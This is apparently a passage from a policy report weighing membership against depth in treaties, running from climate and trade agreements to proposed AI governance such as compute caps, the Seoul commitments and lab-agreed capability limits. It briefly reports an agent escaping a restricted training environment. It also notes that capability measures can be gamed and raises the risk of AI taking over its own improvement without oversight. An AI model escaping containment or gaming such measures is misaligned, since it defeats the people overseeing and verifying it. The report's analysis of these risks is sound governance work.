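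In other agreements, states can have different obligations. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases gave countries different targets, and the Montreal Protocol did not require them all to use the same amount of CFCs. GATT members did not have to charge identical tariffs, and GATT's founders invited many states, including some of the most protectionist, such as India. Gilligan's model fits trade imperfectly, because members can deny outsiders lower tariffs but not cleaner air. He expects the same result for trade but does not derive it.

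A complete ban is a harder case for his argument, because it sets the same level, zero, for every member. Negotiators can still vary the deadlines, exemptions and help that each country receives, but they cannot allow a reluctant state a permanently looser limit without giving up the ban.

### Which treaties attract members

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, asked which kinds of treaty attract members. For 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to all countries, they counted the ratifications each had by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. They argued that depth has several components, which may affect membership differently, so they recorded separately whether each treaty had features such as numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and financial or technical aid.

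Treaties with specific numerical targets had 30 percent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar treaties without them. Treaties with monitoring clauses and treaties with enforcement clauses each had about 6 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Treaties with provisions for settling disputes had 29 percent more. Treaties that provided aid to developing countries had 648 percent more, or about seven and a half times as many, which was by far the largest difference. In this model, a treaty with both targets and such aid would attract about five times as many members as a treaty with neither. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that governments do not necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get wide participation.

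The finding on enforcement is uncertain, since its standard error makes the data compatible with anything from about 22 percent fewer ratifications to 44 percent more. The aid figure is clearly different from zero, but it probably overstates what a government would achieve by adding an aid clause, because negotiators are most likely to offer aid when they are already seeking the participation of many developing countries. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully correct for this problem. They also suspect that they underestimate how much targets deter states, because negotiators who want many members may soften a treaty before states decide whether to ratify it.

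Numerical targets are also a rough measure of depth. A cap set above what the parties would have emitted anyway is specific but requires nothing of them. A country can ratify a treaty with targets without accepting a target itself. The Kyoto Protocol had 109 ratifications in this dataset, but its emission targets applied only to a listed group of mainly industrialised countries. This is compatible with Gilligan's argument, but it means that a treaty can have many more members than the number that have promised to change their behaviour.

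The first of two caveats from Bernauer and colleagues is that many monitoring and enforcement clauses may be nominal. Their data record only whether a treaty has such a clause, not whether it has any force, and governments have little reason to avoid a treaty over penalties they never expect to face. The result therefore cannot show how states would respond to penalties large enough to deter cheating on a deep agreement.

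The other caveat is that states may never negotiate over the hardest problems, or may fail to agree when they do. This is the selection problem raised about compliance in 1996, applied to membership. Governments that expect a demanding treaty to drive states away can write an easier one or drop the subject. The treaties that survive will then understate how much depth reduces membership.

Bernauer and colleagues reply that if bargaining removed everything states disliked, all treaties would attract similar numbers of ratifications, but the number in their data ranges from 1 to 180. They also find similar results when they divide countries by income, population and type of government. These checks show that negotiators do not anticipate every objection and that the results do not depend on one group of countries, but they provide no information about treaties that were never written.

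### The growth of the GATT and the WTO

Another way to test the trade-off is to follow one institution as it grows. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) did this for the GATT and the WTO. They estimated how much more two countries trade when both are members, and whether this increase shrinks as membership grows. They call the increase "de facto depth", but in this report's terms it measures effectiveness.

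They expected it to shrink because both institutions decide by consensus. Every new member can block new rules, and without those rules states can replace forbidden tariffs with barriers that existing rules do not cover. Consensus can also weaken enforcement. The WTO ended the veto over rulings, but any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 the appeals body had only one of the three judges it needed to hear a case.

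Their main estimates show the expected decline. In 1948, when the GATT had ten members by their count, two members traded about 20 percent more with each other than they otherwise would have. The effect became indistinguishable from zero once membership passed about 60, around 1964. In the WTO, two members traded almost 50 percent more with each other in 1995, when there were 98 members, but the effect was indistinguishable from zero by 2005, when there were about 148.

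The GATT result depends on the method. The main estimates leave out trade flows below $500,000. When Bearce and colleagues used a stricter method that keeps small and zero flows, the GATT had no detectable benefit at any membership size, so no decline could be measured. The WTO's effect still faded, and disappeared once membership reached roughly 125 to 135. With looser controls, GATT membership more than doubled trade at the start, and the benefit shrank as the institution grew but never disappeared. The WTO's effect also declined, but the decline was clear only when they analysed the WTO years separately. The evidence of decline is therefore more consistent for the WTO than for the GATT.

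The effect of size is also hard to separate from the effect of time, since membership rose in most years. For example, governments may have made the easiest tariff cuts first, so that later cuts achieved less. The statistical controls remove changes in each country's overall trade from year to year, but not a general change in the effect of membership. The decline persists in estimates that also let the effect vary with the age of each institution, although it is smaller for the WTO.

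The GATT's formal rules became deeper even as its membership grew. The Uruguay Round extended them to services and intellectual property when the GATT had about a hundred members. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the United States and the European Community, and see it as an exception. The next round, which began in Doha in 2001, ended without agreement after 14 years. A rule that gives every member a veto may thus be a greater obstacle than a large membership in itself.

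Even if the average benefit of membership did decline, new members may not have made the old ones cooperate less. The estimate covers all pairs of members, so it would also fall if later members gained little from joining. Gilligan notes that many former colonies of GATT members joined almost as a formality. If those countries opened their markets very little, they would have lowered the average without weakening anyone else's commitments, and keeping them out would not have deepened cooperation among the founders.

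## Judging proposed AI agreements

Scholars began applying the trade-off between membership and depth to AI before any AI treaty existed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) concluded that a single international body for AI would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation".

Cihon and colleagues' main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected trouble in the US Senate, so they settled for national pledges and reviews, which the president could accept without Senate approval. This weakened the demands on every party, and American membership proved temporary anyway. For military AI, Cihon and colleagues discuss negotiating separate treaties on testing standards, liability and limits on use, so that powerful states can join some even if they refuse the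 rest.

"Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" presents the trade-off between the number of members and the depth of cooperation as a feature of all multilateral agreements, which is more than the evidence from trade and environmental treaties supports. Some of the paper's own figures do not fit it. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while in the Uruguay Round 125 parties agreed on a larger cut, 38 percent, but took 91 months. For AI, delay could be a worse problem than shallow commitments, because developers may have moved on to other methods by the time a rule takes effect.

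They may already be doing so. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws on advanced AI largely assume that models improve through larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, called the international response to AI "overwhelmingly non-binding" and argued that the states and companies with power over AI may have little reason to use it for a common end. Both concerns fit the argument of Downs and colleagues, but that argument is based on research on arms, trade and pollution, so applying it to particular AI agreements is an inference.

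### A cap that can look empty or strict

An agreement's depth is how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Depth is hard to judge when the regulated activity is growing fast. In an example with invented numbers, the largest AI training run today uses 10²⁷ computing operations, and the size of the largest run grows fourfold each year. Governments agree that no run may exceed 10²⁸ operations for the next two years.

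| Assumption about growth without the cap | Largest run after two years | Reduction the cap requires |
|---|---|---|
| None (status quo) | 10²⁷ | None |
| Threefold a year | 9 × 10²⁷ | None |
| Fourfold a year (trend) | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 37.5 percent |

Compared with the status quo, the cap permits a tenfold increase and seems to constrain no one. If the trend continues, the cap would bind only after about 20 months, when the largest run would reach 10²⁸. Perfect compliance over the first year and a half would therefore not show that the cap had any effect. If growth were slower than about 3.2-fold a year (the square root of 10), the cap would not bind within two years, and forecasters could easily disagree about whether growth will be that slow. The cap also affects developers unequally. A developer whose largest run is a tenth of the leader's would reach only 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years, so it could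 ignore the cap while it caught up.

Even a binding cap may achieve little if developers learn to do more with each operation. Suppose that each year better methods double what a given amount of computing can achieve (another invented figure). After two years, a run at the cap would be worth 40 of today's largest runs, compared with 64 without the cap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Tenobrus of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Developers could also put more effort into the methods Caputo describes, and so keep improving their models while complying fully.

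The baseline answers only the first of four questions that the research on treaties suggests for any AI agreement:

1. What would the parties do without it?
2. What would a party gain by cheating?
3. Who would detect a violation, and what would they do about it?
4. Do the parties that matter belong?

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining when a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

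METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. For some of them, publishing one was only a small change, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already issued such policies in 2023. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) covers both policies in its review. The commitments probably influenced companies without a policy more, since several published one shortly before the deadline.

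Withholding a dangerous model would be a much greater departure, because the company would lose revenue and let rivals get ahead. But each company defines intolerable risk for itself, so it can choose a level it does not expect to reach. A count of published frameworks therefore measures compliance with the easy part of the agreement.

Outsiders can check whether a company has a framework but cannot readily check whether the company follows it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments. No body exists under the commitments to settle such a dispute, and there is no penalty for a company found to have broken them, so critics can only engage in what the Chayeses called jawboning. Membership is fairly wide. The twenty companies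 include the Chinese developer Zhipu but not DeepSeek, another leading Chinese company.

### A treaty with a compute threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" for models trained with computing above a set threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set and revise the threshold. During development, they or other public bodies would examine each model above the threshold, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. Other auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used.

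The threshold's level alone does not determine how deep the treaty is, because the threshold is not a cap. The other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold would cover more developers, but testing alone would change little for the leading ones, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already let the American and British institutes test their models. The treaty's depth comes mostly from the power to order a pause. By the logic of the tariff model, that power also creates the greatest temptation to cheat, because a paused developer falls further behind its rivals every week.

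Governments would often have an excuse for not using it. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test can substantially change a model's score, and the British institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government that wanted to protect a national champion could cite this uncertainty, much as Downs warned that states use ambiguous rules to excuse a breach.

Nationality makes the problem worse, because the institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. American officials would then judge American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and each side would have to accept the other's results. Governments can also change what their institutes are for. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States both renamed theirs within two years of the first AI safety summit, in 2023, and that the 2025 summit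 replaced "AI Safety" with "AI Action" in its name.

The proposal is stronger on detection. Inspectors could use customs and financial records, satellite images, visits to data centres and, eventually, devices in the chips. Scholefield and colleagues consider the records the most feasible method and the chip devices the least. They add that an international body might carry out the inspections, to reduce suspicion between states. These methods are better at finding undeclared computing than at determining whether a declared model is dangerous.

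Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to the member states and specify no penalty for a government that refuses to pause its own developer, but they see promise in trade incentives. Under a 2023 plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, an international organisation would certify states that met its standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. These restrictions could attract members and punish violators. But they would probably put the least pressure on the United States and China, which have the strongest AI industries. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty cannot be effective without both countries.

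### Limits agreed between laboratories

A more recent proposal would start with companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

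*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That goes too far, since the depth of a limit without a number is unknown, not zero. The companies have at least begun to publish the data needed to estimate it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on the proposed measure, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds with Anthropic's. Projecting these trends would give a rough idea of when each company would reach a given limit without an agreement.

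The measure, perplexity, describes how well a model predicts text. At each step the model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every word or fragment of a word). If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. The quantity inside the brackets is the model's loss, and Pachocki and Kaplan treat the two measures as equivalent.

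Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company's loss figure describes its model after pretraining, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and assist users. A limit on loss would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, because a company could stop pretraining at the permitted loss, improve its model by other means and still comply.

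Perplexity still has an advantage over a compute cap, because it registers some efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. Tenobrus considers it a clear improvement for that reason, though not necessarily the right measure. Pachocki would combine it with other measurements, but those have problems too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also finds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

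OpenAI's own account makes the temptation to cheat clear, and the situation looks like a mixed-motive game. The company argues that without shared rules, cautious developers will fall behind. OpenAI reports that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause also makes it harder to establish what companies would do without an agreement, because it shows that a company may exercise some restraint anyway, at least after an accident.

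Outside evaluators could help to detect violations. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his principles for such laws include embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A law could attach penalties to violations, and governments can punish companies more easily than each other, as the history of oil tankers showed.

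The competition that makes an AI agreement necessary also limits what the parties will show each other. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. A rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the basis for it.

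Several of the leading companies seem willing to talk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports favourable responses from Altman and from Elon Musk of SpaceX. Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. A limit that preserves the companies' current ranking would suit the leader, so those further behind may demand looser terms. An agreement among American companies would also leave their Chinese competitors free to continue.

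### When a shallow agreement is still useful

Some problems in AI governance are close to coordination games. If developers used the same scale to measure their models, or safety institutes described test results in the same way, each would have good reason to follow the convention. Such an agreement would need little enforcement, and it might make a later limit possible by giving the parties a shared way to define it. Developers would have less reason to report honestly on the scale. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, so each company has some reason to withhold or distort its own figures.

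A shallow agreement can also be a first step toward a deeper one. Scholefield and colleagues discuss framework conventions, which begin with general obligations and add specific ones through later protocols. The Council of Europe adopted one in 2024, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work they review, recommend a framework convention for AI but warn that it could be too broad. They suggest listing the planned protocols at the outset, with a timetable for negotiating them. Outsiders could then check progress against the timetable, and repeated missed dates would suggest that governments had never wanted to go beyond the initial agreement.

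A first step could get in the way of a better one. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective central institution may block more promising efforts. Weak obligations also don't guarantee wide membership. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred states had joined none.

Insisting on demanding terms can keep important states out. A strict treaty without the United States or China would leave the most powerful developers unregulated, however much its members changed their behaviour. Negotiators could offer a reluctant state a looser limit, as Gilligan suggests for pollution. But if governments see AI as a source of military advantage, they will care about their relative position, and few would agree to let a rival build more powerful systems than they could build themselves.

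### If one violation could bring a lasting lead

In the tariff model, a cheater gains for one period before the other side responds. A violation of an AI agreement might bring an advantage that continues after the response. If so, the threat of suspending the agreement would be a much weaker deterrent.

Suppose again, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 units to each party in every period and that cheating brings an immediate gain of 40. With the earlier discount factor of 0.95, a cheater punished by endless suspension loses 19 times 10, or 190 units, which is far more than the gain. Now suppose that the violation also brings a lead worth 8 units in every later period. If the lead lasts forever, it adds 152 units, and the total gain of 192 exceeds the loss. If it lasts only ten periods, it adds about 61, for a total of about 101, and the threat of suspension still deters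 cheating.

More generally, let G be the immediate gain, T the value of the agreement per period and A the value of a permanent lead per period. Even an endless suspension deters cheating only if

G + 19A ≤ 19T

When the lead is worth as much per period as the agreement, even a permanent suspension would not deter a violation that also brings an immediate gain. Other penalties, such as trade restrictions, could make a violation less attractive. But the calculation also assumes that the other parties can still punish the violator, and a state or company far enough ahead might be able to resist or ignore them.

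How long a lead in AI would last is uncertain. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a small advantage in models would become military dominance, because military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If competitors can catch up within months, the ordinary logic of punishment still applies. A lead would last longer if a company could use its best model to build a better one, and so pull further ahead. Kaplan wants a limit mainly to prevent this kind of self-improvement from happening without human oversight.

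If leads do last, the timing of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. Inspectors would have to discover a forbidden training run while it was still under way, and someone would need the authority to stop it.
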